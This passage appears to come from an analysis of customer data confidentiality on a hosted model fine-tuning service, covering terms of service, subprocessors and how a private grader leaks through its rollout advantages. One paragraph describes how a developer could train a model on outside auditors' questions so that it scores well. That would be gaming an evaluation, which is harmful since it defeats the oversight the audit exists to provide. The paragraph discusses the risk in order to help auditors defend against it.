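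The section on data processing lets the company anonymize personal data, which it defines as information within customers' content, and use the result for its own purposes. This is hard to reconcile with the promise. A concerned customer could ask for clearer wording.

The standard terms also ban uploads of legally protected data, including health and financial information. A separate enterprise agreement overrides those terms, so the hospital in the earlier example, which wanted to train a model to use patient records, would need one that allowed such uploads.

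Private networking and encrypted exports protect the data from outsiders but not from the host, which has to process the tokens to train on them. Sending integers instead of text doesn't help, because the host has the tokenizer and can convert them back.

A few other companies may handle the data too. The terms list Google Cloud for computing, Cloudflare for content delivery, WorkOS for logins and OpenAI for its moderation service, which classifies text as harmful or harmless. They don't specify which text goes to OpenAI, which would matter to a researcher whose unpublished prompts are meant to test OpenAI's models. The host must give customers 14 days' notice before adding a subcontractor, and customers can object on grounds of confidentiality or security.

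A private reward function can also leak through its results, because the host can tell from each advantage whether an answer scored above or below the others in its group. A run of 100 steps with 512 rollouts each gives the host 51,200 graded answers, probably enough to train a rough imitation of many graders. For a company whose expertise is in its grader, the host's promise not to use this data matters more than keeping the grader's code on its own machines.

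Outside auditors have a similar problem when they test a secret model through its developer's interface. The developer can read their questions and could train the next version to answer them well. The auditors would need a contractual promise like Tinker's, and should still hold back some questions for a single final test.

Protecting customers' data makes misuse harder to investigate. Microsoft doesn't store training data for its safety evaluations and records only whether the model can be deployed. If the model causes harm months later, the evaluation record won't show what was in the training file. If protected hardware hid the data from the host entirely, the host could screen jobs only by running its checks inside that hardware.
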